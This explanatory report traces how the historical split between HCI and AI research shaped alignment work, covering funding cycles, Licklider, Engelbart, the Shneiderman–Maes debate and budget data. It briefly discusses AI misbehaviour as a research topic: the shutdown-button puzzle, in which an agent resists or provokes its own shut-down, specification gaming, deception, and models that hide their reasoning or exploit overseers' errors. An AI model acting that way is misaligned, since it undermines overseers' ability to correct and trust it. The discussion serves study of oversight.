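# How the historical separation of HCI and AI research shaped what alignment studies

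## The two fields and the question between them

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the field that studies and designs how people use computers. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do what otherwise takes human intelligence. The two have often shared university departments, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon are regarded as founding figures in both. For most of their history, however, they had different funders, goals, methods and meeting places. AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend or value, developed mainly within AI research. Several critics, most of them from HCI, believe that alignment researchers therefore overlooked questions about people and machines that others had studied for decades.

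### What each field tries to produce

AI took its name from a funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955). The proposal asked for two months and ten men to test the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". The goal was to build machines that could use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. Most of the founders were mathematicians and logicians, who were interested in people mainly as a source of hints. McCarthy later recalled that only Newell and Simon, among the Dartmouth participants, studied human behaviour. He is quoted in *AI and HCI* (Grudin, 2009), a social history by an HCI researcher who had worked in several AI groups.

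Human factors is older, having begun during the Second World War. It studies trained operators of systems such as aircraft and control rooms. According to the field's professional body, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), wartime conditions made large changes to equipment unlikely, so the first specialists worked on selecting and training operators and on how people detect and recognise signals. After the war they moved into the design of whole systems. Psychologists, physiologists, engineers and physicians planned a national society, which held its first meeting in Tulsa, Oklahoma, on 25 September 1957. The field produces knowledge about human abilities and limits that designers can apply, including which jobs to give to the person and which to the machine.

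The airline autopilot shows a problem that this division of labour produced. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (Xu, Dainoff and colleagues, 2021) describes how the autopilot moved pilots from flying the aircraft to supervising the automation. When something happens that the autopilot's designers did not plan for, the pilot has to take over at once. Human factors researchers were therefore studying how people supervise a usually reliable machine long before anyone had a chatbot to supervise.

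HCI formed later than AI. A 1982 meeting in Gaithersburg, Maryland, led to SIGCHI, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) special interest group on computer-human interaction, which held its first CHI conference in Boston in December 1983. *A Chronology of SIGCHI Conferences 1983 to 2022* (Kumar, Adams and colleagues, 2022) records that a group within the Human Factors Society cosponsored the conference and that the 58 papers covered topics such as command languages, prototyping, user documentation and physical input devices. Cognitive psychologists and human factors engineers outnumbered computer scientists in the early years. In Grudin's account, the CHI community differed from human factors in its interest in discretionary use. Someone with a home computer can give up on a program and buy another, whereas a pilot or a data-entry clerk uses the system that the job requires.

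SIGCHI defines HCI as the design, evaluation and implementation of interactive systems for human use, together with the study of what happens around them. The teaching notes *What's HCI?* date this definition to 1992. The field's membership is mixed, and *HCI*, a unit in ACM's model computing curriculum, draws on psychology, ergonomics, computer science, graphic and product design, anthropology and engineering. The field's boundaries are loose, and it also drew on older ideas, including J. C. R. Licklider's and Douglas Engelbart's writing on computers as partners to human thought. In this report, "HCI" mainly means the community around CHI, and "human factors" means the older field.

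### Alignment and its beginnings

Definitions of alignment vary in scope. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015) uses the term more broadly, for the problem of creating artificially intelligent systems "such that running them is a good idea". A person who wants a spreadsheet formula and a person who fears human extinction can both complain of misalignment, but they may want different research.

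Histories of alignment often start in 1960 with Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes programs that learned to beat their own programmers at checkers after ten to twenty hours of play. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output, for example, could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. Wiener concluded that before people start such a machine, they need to know whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

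Wiener's warning applies to machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", a condition that tends to get less attention than the rest of the sentence. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers from HCI, language processing and machine learning, quotes the warning with an ellipsis in place of those words. The cut is understandable in a short historical aside, but it removes half of the problem. Wiener devoted a good part of the article to the person who is supposed to intervene, whom he compared to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because the patient receives no feedback about the body's position. An off switch is of little use to someone who cannot tell in time that it is needed. Alignment researchers cite the article for the problem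 of choosing a purpose, but it also raises a problem about operators and information, of the kind that human factors specialists already worked on.

The theme of purpose developed through speculation about machines far more intelligent than people. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to Burden et al., more formal work began in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and drew the arguments together in *Superintelligence* (2014). These writers modelled an advanced system as a rational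 agent that picks whichever action has the highest expected value by its own measure, an idea they borrowed from decision theory and AI.

One result from this period illustrates the role of people in the model. Nate Soares and colleagues considered an agent with a shut-down button and asked how much the agent should value its overseers pressing it. An agent that values this too little has reason to resist, and one that values it too much has reason to provoke them into pressing. Burden et al. explain that an exactly indifferent agent has reason to gamble on a very good outcome and to bring about its own shut-down whenever the gamble fails. This is a real difficulty, and nobody in HCI had posed it in this form. But the overseers in the puzzle can only press the button, and the puzzle concerns what the machine will do about that. It doesn't cover how the overseers would know when to press,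 which was the subject of Wiener's ataxia comparison.

The word "alignment" became more common in these years. Shen and colleagues trace one influential wording to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2014 that a helpful autonomous system must align its values with those of the humans around it. Yudkowsky lists "Friendly AI" among the research area's other names. Neural networks improved sharply from 2012, giving researchers working systems to experiment on. The *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, places several beginnings in 2016: the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set out safety problems for machine-learning researchers; the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI; and the decision of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, to make AI safety a focus area. From about then, alignment had an agenda that machine-learning labs could pursue.

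### Raters, users and two kinds of calibration

A rater is paid to judge AI outputs for training or evaluation, while a user relies on an AI system for their own purposes. For example, a company might pay a rater to pick the better of two summaries of a tenancy agreement. A tenant might ask a chatbot to summarise the same agreement before signing it. If the summary leaves out the penalty for moving out early, the tenant may lose a month's rent, but the rater loses nothing. The rater also has a second summary for comparison, whereas the tenant has only one and may not want to read the original.

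Calibration also has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Model calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. User calibration is the match between a user's trust in a system and what the system can do. For example, a weather app's forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on seven out of every ten days for which the app gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. A commuter who takes a 30 per cent chance to mean it will stay dry, and regularly gets wet, is still badly calibrated. Showing the forecast differently might help this commuter, but improving its accuracy would not help much.

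Three methods of supervision, each with its own literature, recur throughout what follows.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses raters' judgements to train a model. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and raters choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the original model so that its answers earn high predicted scores. The raters' comparisons take the place of a written definition of good behaviour, which nobody has managed to produce.

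RLHF works only as well as raters can judge outputs, and some outputs are too long or too difficult for them to judge. In an early example of this problem from mathematics, a panel of twelve referees worked for four years on a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and reported that they could not certify it. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Some of these methods reduce the time supervision takes. Others help the supervisor, for instance by using a second AI system to look for mistakes in the first one's work. Google DeepMind calls the AI-assisted kind amplified oversight.

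Interface-level oversight happens later, once someone is using the system. It is supervision through what the system shows its user and lets the user stop, correct or approve. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) breaks it into parts, using the example of someone who asks a coding assistant for a to-do app. Before writing any code, the assistant can describe what it is about to build, such as a JavaScript app for adding and deleting items, so that the user can correct a misunderstanding. It can also list the software libraries it plans to use and let the user change them. Afterwards, it can run the code in a protected environment where the user can see whether it works. Terry and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind, contrast this with RLHF, which they class as non-interactive because it shapes the model before anyone uses it.

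### The claim and what would support it

Gilbert (2024) makes the most sweeping version of the criticism in *HCC Is All You Need*. HCC is human-centred computing, an academic field that includes HCI. Gilbert argues that alignment, meaning bringing a complex technology into line with what people want from it, is HCC. For over forty years, HCC researchers have asked which people a technology is for, how to find out what those people want, and how stable those wants are. Gilbert thinks alignment researchers should draw on that work instead of "re-inventing" it "under new names".

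Gilbert's paper is very short and partly a joke (it restates its argument as an equation "in an effort to observe norms"), and it gives no worked example of a finding that alignment researchers reinvented. It also covers only what Gilbert calls the sensible kind of alignment, which excludes writing on superintelligence. Others have made narrower complaints that are easier to check. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, observes that researchers who collect human feedback often treat the interface as an implementation detail, although raters can judge only what they see on the screen. *SPEAR* (2026) similarly says that alignment methods often reduce people to suppliers of labels, rankings, demonstrations or evaluations. Shen and colleagues object that much of the machine-learning and philosophical work treats alignment as static and one-way, with the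 machine adjusting to fixed human goals. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (2025) names three alignment workshops held at machine-learning conferences in 2024 and calls the HCI community's voice "notably absent" from such events.

These observations come from people who want more HCI in alignment, and the last is from a proposal for a workshop meant to provide it. None of them is backed by quantitative evidence. They agree well enough to make a gap plausible, but two other papers from the same circle suggest that existing HCI work could not have fully closed it. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) credits HCI researchers with seeing that people often work out what they want by using a system, but concedes that HCI methods are specific to particular domains and have not yet been extended to general-purpose models. Participants in the workshop behind *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*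 (2026) named insufficient theory of human-AI interaction as the most common conceptual barrier to progress. If these accounts are right, alignment researchers who had turned to the HCI literature in 2016 would have found good questions but fewer answers they could use.

This report examines the claim that alignment researchers took their questions from AI, and therefore missed some that researchers in HCI and human factors already studied. The claim is mainly causal, so it needs more support than a gap between the two literatures. Such a gap is easy to show, but it does not establish that the old separation of the fields produced it.

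The causal claim should be supported by an account of how the separation affected what alignment studies. Funders may have paid for one kind of work, or AI researchers, given their goals, may have seen the user as a temporary inconvenience. Reviewers may have rewarded benchmark results over studies of people, or the standard models may have represented humans only as sources of data. Any of these influences should have left traces in budgets, citations or experimental designs.

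The explanation also depends on timing. The neglected work must be older than the alignment research, which is clear enough for work on pilots and autopilots but less clear for work on conversation with a general-purpose model. The fields must also still have been separate when alignment research took shape. Grudin, whose history is a main source for the separation, complicates this second condition. He wrote in 2009, seven years before the machine-learning agenda of 2016, that AI and HCI were converging and that greater interaction was "all but inevitable". Anyone who blames the separation must therefore show that it continued after 2009, or that alignment's founders had already absorbed its habits.

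Finally, no other explanation should account for the pattern better. The obvious alternative is subject matter. Writers on superintelligence worried about machines that did not exist and therefore had no users to observe, and they might have ignored interfaces even if AI and HCI had been a single field since 1956. Terry and colleagues, who know both literatures, set aside deceptive AI and specification gaming (when a system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats its purpose) to concentrate on end users. Some of the distance between the fields may thus reflect a sensible division of labour. RLHF is harder to explain this way, because people have been central to the method from the start, reading outputs on a screen and choosing between them.

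## How funding and time horizons drove the fields apart

Funding is the easiest possible cause to check because it leaves records. Grudin argues that AI and HCI had different sponsors, with different timescales and very different prices for the machines involved. Governments paid for most AI research. They could wait longer for results, and they bought mainframes and later specialised workstations that few other customers could afford. The HCI researchers around CHI drew support and research problems from companies that sold mass-market products and wanted to improve computers that people would soon be buying.

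These arrangements gave the two groups little to work on together. A researcher who expected machines to understand speech within a few years had little interest in command names or screen layouts, which such machines would make obsolete. An HCI researcher who wanted to watch ordinary people use AI would have struggled to find any who did. The fields also competed for grants, students and attention within computer science departments. Grudin concludes that HCI languished when AI was in favour and thrived during AI winters, when funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply.

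Time horizons also affected how each side judged a product. Software that learns a person's habits may be worse than an ordinary menu on the first day but better after a month, and a one-hour usability test would measure only the early period. Lieberman (2009), in *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities*, argues that AI interfaces often do poorly in short comparisons for this reason and that longer studies would be fairer. Lieberman, who published in both fields, also blames many AI developers for caring mainly about the learning algorithm and rushing the interface. Users and funders then took the poor test results as evidence against AI itself. HCI researchers came to see AI as unreliable, while AI researchers came to see interfaces as cosmetic.

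### Booms and winters

Grudin's cycle starts around 1960, after the first reasoning and translation programs had disappointed. The managers of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wanted new uses for two large government-funded computers, so they gave access to Ivan Sutherland, a graduate student, who built Sketchpad, a drawing program with the first graphical user interface. Grudin describes this as the first of several times that HCI benefited from resources AI had stopped using.

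The lull was short. The Soviet launch of Sputnik had renewed American interest in science, and in 1962 J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, became director of the computing office at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (later DARPA). Project MAC at MIT, which came to include Marvin Minsky's AI group, received about $14 million in 1963 and more than $20 million a year by the late 1960s, in 2009 dollars. Licklider's office also funded a growing number of AI laboratories elsewhere. The money made AI researchers financially independent within their departments, so they needed their colleagues less.

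Licklider was less confident about AI than the people he funded. He cited an Air Force estimate that intelligent machines might be twenty years away. Within that time, he allowed five years to develop a partnership between people and computers and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Minsky told *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. Anyone who believed him had little reason to spend a career improving text editors. Forecasts influenced both sponsors and researchers, so they account for part of what Grudin attributes to funding.

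The British and American governments cut funding for AI in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British government a report that readers took as a verdict against AI, and British funding almost disappeared. ARPA cut back its AI projects and ended a large speech-understanding programme in 1975. Over the following years, influential HCI laboratories formed at Xerox PARC, IBM, Digital, Bell Labs, the British Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit and the University of California San Diego. Their staff were central to the growth of SIGCHI. A promising joint effort also ended during the downturn. Terry Winograd, Donald Norman, Daniel Bobrow and others had studied how well a program could hold a conversation in English. They found usability problems, and the task was much harder than expected. They published in 1977, and the collaboration then dissolved.

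Funding for AI returned after Japan announced its "Fifth Generation" computing project in 1981. European and British programmes spent over $200 million a year on AI. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative began in 1983, and its annual budget reached $400 million in 1988, in 2009 dollars. Its researchers had promised an autonomous land vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a battlefield management system. By the end of the decade DARPA had spent $2 billion and had received none of the three, and it cut the funding.

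AI's decline was visible in attendance at the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which peaked at 4,000 to 5,000 between 1986 and 1988, dropped below 3,000 in 1990 and below 2,000 in 1991, and was slightly under 1,000 when Grudin wrote in 2009. Over the 1990s many computer science departments hired HCI staff and added the subject to their core courses, and the number of HCI graduate students rose as the number in AI fell. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, notes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that the 1991 model curriculum for computer science recommended nine lecture hours on AI and robotics, on a par with HCI.

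### Where the account runs into trouble

The AI winter of the 1970s may not have been much of a downturn. Haigh argued this in an earlier Communications of the ACM column, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), using the membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on AI. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst five years, it had 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members. Membership is a poor measure of research money, and Haigh accepts that the famous laboratories may have suffered. Researchers from those laboratories later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs, which may be why their experience became the standard history. If AI was growing in most other places, HCI's growth in the same years did not depend on AI's decline.

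The cuts had causes besides disappointment with AI. According to Haigh, the British research council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress worried during the Vietnam War that the military had too much influence over universities, and in 1973 it prohibited ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. That restriction would have applied equally to research on office software.

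HCI also grew during the AI boom of the 1980s, which is a further difficulty for the theory that AI winters drove its growth. The first CHI conference took place in 1983, the year Strategic Computing began. By Grudin's dating, the commercial success of the Macintosh brought computer scientists into the community in 1985. Grudin could fairly reply that SIGCHI grew out of laboratories founded in the preceding AI winter. But if we allow a delay of several years, almost any growth in HCI can be attributed to some AI winter, which makes the theory hard to test.

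The AI boom of the 1980s brought the fields closer together for a time. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an American industrial consortium founded in 1982 in response to competition from Japan, hired many HCI researchers, including Grudin, for projects connected with AI. In the late 1980s the CHI conference carried more papers on adaptive interfaces and on systems that gave users advice. When the money ran out, MCC disbanded its HCI programme and the number of AI papers at CHI fell. Grudin's account of this period fits badly with the idea that AI booms drove the fields apart. However, the contact took place on AI's terms. MCC turned down some HCI proposals because they did not promise to raise productivity tenfold, a standard better suited to speculative AI research than to studies of interface features such as menus.

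The clearest case of direct competition between the fields comes from an AI winter. After DARPA withdrew its funding, AI researchers turned to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds American university science. Grudin writes that much of the budget of NSF's Human Interaction Program then went to AI topics. A programme manager told him in the early 1990s that he was proudest of doubling the already large funding for natural-language research. Another manager quietly moved a significant part of the budget for collaboration systems to AI researchers whom DARPA had dropped, to the dismay of the associate director who found out. This is good evidence that the fields competed for the same money, though it rests on one participant's recollection and Grudin gives no sums. The timing is also the reverse of what his cycle predicts, since HCI lost money to AI while AI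 was out of favour.

HCI did not inherit DARPA's earlier spending either. Haigh, drawing on a history of Strategic Computing by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, reports that the agency redirected its computing research towards high-performance numerical machines. HCI probably grew in the 1990s because millions of people had bought personal computers and companies needed those computers to be usable. This would have happened even without an AI winter.

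Grudin limits his history to the CHI community. That limit matters more for alignment than for his own argument, because much of the early research on supervising automation came from human factors, which is outside his main focus. Human factors had sponsors similar to AI's. In the 1980s, for example, the American and British governments funded considerable human factors work on speech systems and expert systems. The two fields therefore often had the same customers, similar machines and generous budgets. If alignment researchers later overlooked what was known about pilots and autopilots, a difference in funding does not explain it well.

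Grudin's account is strongest on time horizons. An AI researcher who expected general intelligence soon could treat users' difficulties as temporary, whoever funded the work. That attitude didn't depend on competition for grants, and researchers could pass it on to the next generation even when money was plentiful.

### Did HCI shrink when AI rose again?

In 2009 Grudin expected the fields to converge because processing and storage had become cheap enough to run machine learning on ordinary computers. As a result, HCI researchers could study it and AI researchers had users to think about. He was less sure where the two groups would meet. Attendance at both AAAI and CHI had peaked years earlier, and many prominent HCI researchers had left computer science departments for schools of information, further from their AI colleagues.

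The AI boom that began around 2012 is a fair test of his account. If AI and HCI compete for a fixed supply of people and money, this boom, the largest in AI's history, should have hurt HCI badly.

There is no sign of this at CHI. The conference received 1,130 submissions in 2009, according to the listing site MyHuiban's *Conference Information*, and 2,592 in 2018, according to *CHI 2018*, an entry in ConfIDent, a wiki of academic events. In *Papers Chairs' Welcome*, the conference's paper chairs, Bozzon, Kosch and colleagues (2026), report 4,046 submissions in 2024, 5,014 in 2025 and 6,730 in 2026, of which they accepted 1,702. Submissions therefore grew about sixfold in seventeen years, and by two thirds in the last two.

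AI grew faster. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS had 1,676 attendees in 2012 and about 26,400 registrants in 2025, according to NeurIPS (2025). NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The 2025 total was more than four times the number sent to CHI. Organisers proposed 477 workshops for the December 2026 meeting, which NeurIPS (2026) describes as a significant increase on the year before. HCI became a smaller part of a much larger body of research, which differs from the languishing that Grudin described in earlier booms.

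Some of CHI's growth may even have come from the AI boom, since new AI products give HCI researchers new things to study. Submission totals can't show whether it did. *Insights into the Papers Track Post-PC Meeting Outcomes* (Mayer and Freeman, 2026) breaks the 2026 submissions down by subcommittee, and none of the eighteen is named for AI. The two largest cover learning (537 submissions) and health (507), which could include papers on AI tutors or AI diagnosis tools.

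The evidence on content is better, though it stops in 2021. For *A 20-Year Analysis of the Intersection of HCI and AI Research*, Feng, Li and colleagues collected some 14,000 CHI and NeurIPS papers from 2001 to 2021 and used a language model to measure, year by year, how similar the two conferences' abstracts were in subject. CHI papers became steadily more like NeurIPS papers. When the researchers instead compared CHI papers from a single year with two decades of NeurIPS papers, the trend was generally flat. They infer that AI influenced HCI more than HCI influenced AI. Similarity is weak evidence of influence, because HCI researchers may have been writing about the machine learning in the products around them. Still, the result suggests that the convergence Grudin foresaw did happen, mostly because HCI moved toward AI.

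### Public budgets

The United States government publishes budget figures for both kinds of research through its programme for networking and information technology research and development (NITRD). Only the most recent years are comparable, and the figures can't be compared back to 2012, because the categories changed. According to NITRD, officials moved HCI into a new category for human interaction, communication and augmentation in the 2018 budget year. In 2020, they created a separate AI category and rewrote the human-interaction category to remove the overlap and focus on groups rather than individuals. The table uses the NITRD (2026) budget supplement and gives amounts in millions of dollars.

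| | 2024, actual | 2025, estimate | 2026, request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, all agencies | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| Human interaction, all agencies | 700.3 | 715.4 | 367.0 |
| AI, NSF only | 550.0 | 549.4 | 412.0 |
| Human interaction, NSF only | 98.3 | 78.4 | 30.5 |

Government-wide funding for the two categories grew together until 2025, which is further evidence against a simple trade-off. The President's request for 2026 would cut AI by 22 per cent and human interaction by 49 per cent. Two health agencies account for more than 70 per cent of the proposed cut to human interaction, and much of what they pay for, such as assistive devices, has little to do with the CHI community or with alignment. Actual spending may differ from the request.

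The NSF figures bear more directly on Grudin's account, because NSF is the agency whose managers moved money to AI in the 1990s. NSF's spending on human interaction fell by a fifth between 2024 and 2025, while its AI spending stayed level. For 2026 the administration asked for 61 per cent less for human interaction and 25 per cent less for AI. NSF's computing research outside AI would lose 70 per cent overall, so human interaction would fare slightly better than average. HCI is vulnerable here because it does not share AI's protection from a general cut, but the figures do not show that AI took its money.

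NITRD lists "human-AI collaboration" among the aims of its AI category, next to research on making AI systems interpretable and controllable. A laboratory that studies how one person works with an AI assistant can therefore describe its work as AI research, and in 2026 the categories give it an incentive to do so. Some agencies already count the same work under both headings. The health research agency ARPA-H spent an estimated $77.3 million on human interaction in 2025, and the supplement classifies all of it as relevant to AI.

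### Who pays for alignment research

Grudin's division between governments with long time horizons and companies with short ones does not describe alignment well. The leading AI companies employ many alignment researchers and pay for the computing their experiments need. They also sell chatbots to the public and, like the makers of home computers in the 1980s, compete for discretionary users. A single company can now have a short horizon for its products and a long one for its safety research, with different staff working on each. The companies do not publish alignment budgets in a form that can be compared with HCI funding.

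Outside the companies, the best-known charitable funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million across 21 research areas. Most of the areas concerned the model, such as whether it can hide its reasoning or whether researchers can detect bad behaviour from its internal workings. One area dealt with models that learn to exploit the mistakes of human overseers, a subject that would suit experiments with people.

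Governments have also begun to fund alignment by name. In July 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute opened a fund called the Alignment Project with about £15 million. Its partners included the Canadian AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026, further contributors, including OpenAI, had helped raise the total to about £27 million. The call for proposals covered complexity theory, game theory, learning theory, interpretability and cognitive science. In cognitive science, the institute wanted research on the systematic errors people make when they supervise AI.

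Both calls thus allowed research with human participants, and a psychologist could have applied to either. But they covered people mainly as overseers whose errors might spoil a model's training or evaluation. Neither had a dedicated area for interface design or for ordinary users who have to decide whether to believe an answer.

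## Automation, augmentation and who holds the initiative

Automation means building machines to do a task in a person's place, and augmentation means building machines that make the person better at the task. A funder who thinks of people mainly as overseers is assuming automation, with the machine doing most of the work. The founding texts only partly support the common account that AI researchers worked on automation and HCI researchers on augmentation. If that account is right, alignment researchers inherited the assumption that a person gives the machine a goal and then leaves it to do the work, and they had little reason to study how people and machines might work together.

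### Partners, tools and replacements

J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), which appeared in a human factors journal two years before he took over ARPA's computing office. The title refers to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. In 1957 Licklider had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He wanted computers to take over such clerical work and to respond quickly enough for a person to explore a problem by trial and error. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the very unlikely events for which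 the program had no routine.

Licklider contrasted this partnership with systems that were meant to be fully automatic but fell short. Their operators did whatever the designers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". This description fits a pilot watching an autopilot, and also a rater in RLHF, who supplies a judgement that developers cannot write down as a rule.

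Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, was more interested in the person's whole way of working. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined his aim as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation". His example is an architect at a large screen, assisted by a computer he calls a "clerk". The architect places a building on a hillside, and the clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about the window. Engelbart thought people's effectiveness depended on their artifacts, language, methods and training, and that researchers should improve all four together. He proposed starting with computer programmers, because faster programmers could help build the next improvements.

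John McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1962 and founded an AI laboratory a few miles from Engelbart's group. His researchers worked on robot arms, computer vision, speech recognition and programs that reasoned in formal logic. Unlike Engelbart's work, this continued the Dartmouth programme, in which success meant that the machine could do the task without a person's help.

The people involved were less neatly divided than the contrast between the two laboratories suggests. Licklider's office at ARPA funded both laboratories. McCarthy was also an early advocate of time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. Licklider had named time-sharing as a condition for his partnership because no single user could afford a fast machine. Some researchers later changed fields, including Terry Winograd, who moved from AI to HCI.

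Licklider himself saw partnership as a stage before automation, not a permanent alternative to it. To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he expected this partnership to be fairly long and very productive.

Licklider and Engelbart differed more in emphasis than in how they divided work between people and computers. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, calls their difference the original schism of the field, with Licklider wanting a colleague and Engelbart a tool. Licklider did write of thinking with a computer as one thinks with a colleague, but he gave it mostly routine work, and in tasks such as diagnosis and pattern recognition he expected it to "accept a clearly secondary status". Engelbart's computer "clerk" has much the same job.

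Engelbart and Licklider differed from McCarthy on what a better machine was supposed to do for the person. Engelbart's architect becomes more capable, whereas complete success at McCarthy's laboratory would have left the architect with nothing to do. Writers on superintelligence began from that second outcome. This was reasonable on Licklider's timetable, since they were preparing for the period after the partnership between people and computers. But nobody knew how long the partnership would last, and people have to supervise machines during it as well.

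### Shneiderman and Maes in 1997

By the 1990s the disagreement had moved inside HCI. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated it twice in early 1997, first at a conference on intelligent user interfaces and then at CHI. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, make small reversible changes and see the effect at once, as when they drag a file to the bin. Maes argued for software agents, programs that learn a user's preferences, take the initiative and keep working while the user does something else. Her group had built a marketplace in which a student could tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD for $12, go no lower than $9, and wait most of two months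 before dropping the price.

Maes's best argument was that users had too little attention to manage everything themselves. The personal files of the 1970s stayed where their owner had put them, but the Web was huge, disorganised and constantly changing, and most of its users had no training. People with too much to do have always delegated some of it. A better interface would not remove the need to delegate, because people do not want to do some jobs at all. Maes said she would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for fixing the engine.

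Shneiderman, who had spoken first, made his case with demonstrations. In one, his laboratory had plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders, showing each person's age against the number of days before officials decided on treatment. Some points formed odd lines, which the researchers first took for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found that the lines came from drug raids, with cases from the same county, on the same day, and with the same charge of narcotics possession. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent to anticipate every such pattern, yet a person could notice one in a tenth of a second. The example is weaker now that software can find clusters nobody specified in advance, although someone still has to decide which clusters matter.

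His other argument, which has lasted better, was that people can take responsibility for a result only if they understand the system and can predict what it will do. He said that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encouraged the public to blame computers for failures that programmers or operators had caused.

Both debaters made concessions. In her written statement for the CHI panel, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Maes predicted that direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation", but on stage she called the two approaches complementary. She said that an agent still needed a good interface beneath it, and that users had to be able to bypass the agent and should never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts to its user. He accepted hidden adaptive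 algorithms, like those that adjust a car's engine, as long as the controls remained predictable.

Maes thought she and Shneiderman disagreed partly because they studied different problems. Shneiderman's users were professionals with well-organised data, while hers were untrained people looking for films and web pages. When asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes answered that she had chosen applications in which mistakes did little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Shneiderman wanted the audience to pay more attention to research on supervisory control, the human factors work associated with Thomas Sheridan. He said that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to disengage it in an emergency, even when it could have helped. Agents of the kind Maes worked on can now delete files and spend money, so their mistakes can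 do the serious harm she had tried to avoid, and many of them ask for approval first.

Shneiderman also complained that the organisers of the Autonomous Agents conference, in which Maes was taking part, had refused to include the supervision of agents, or interfaces for programming them, among its topics. In her closing remarks, Maes said only that the field was paying more attention to interfaces. The complaint is one side's account, made in a debate. If it is accurate, it is a rare direct record of agent researchers rejecting a question about oversight from HCI researchers, almost twenty years before the machine-learning agenda for alignment.

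In other respects the debate does not fit the idea that HCI and AI were separate fields. Maes had worked at MIT's AI laboratory, described HCI as one of her specialities and argued for agents at HCI's own conference. She told the audience that most successful agents used machine learning or instructions from users rather than traditional AI techniques. Automation had advocates inside HCI, so the field had no single position on agents for an alignment researcher to learn.

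Shneiderman restates his case in *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. He no longer asks designers to choose between control and automation, and looks forward to greater human control of "ever-increasing automation". Tong explains that Shneiderman treats the two as separate scales and wants designs that score highly on both. A digital camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically but leaves the photographer to take the picture. Shneiderman prefers to call such devices "supertools" rather than teammates. He blames designs that start from machine autonomy for fatal accidents with self-driving cars and for the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. He also wants robots to carry the equivalent of a flight recorder.

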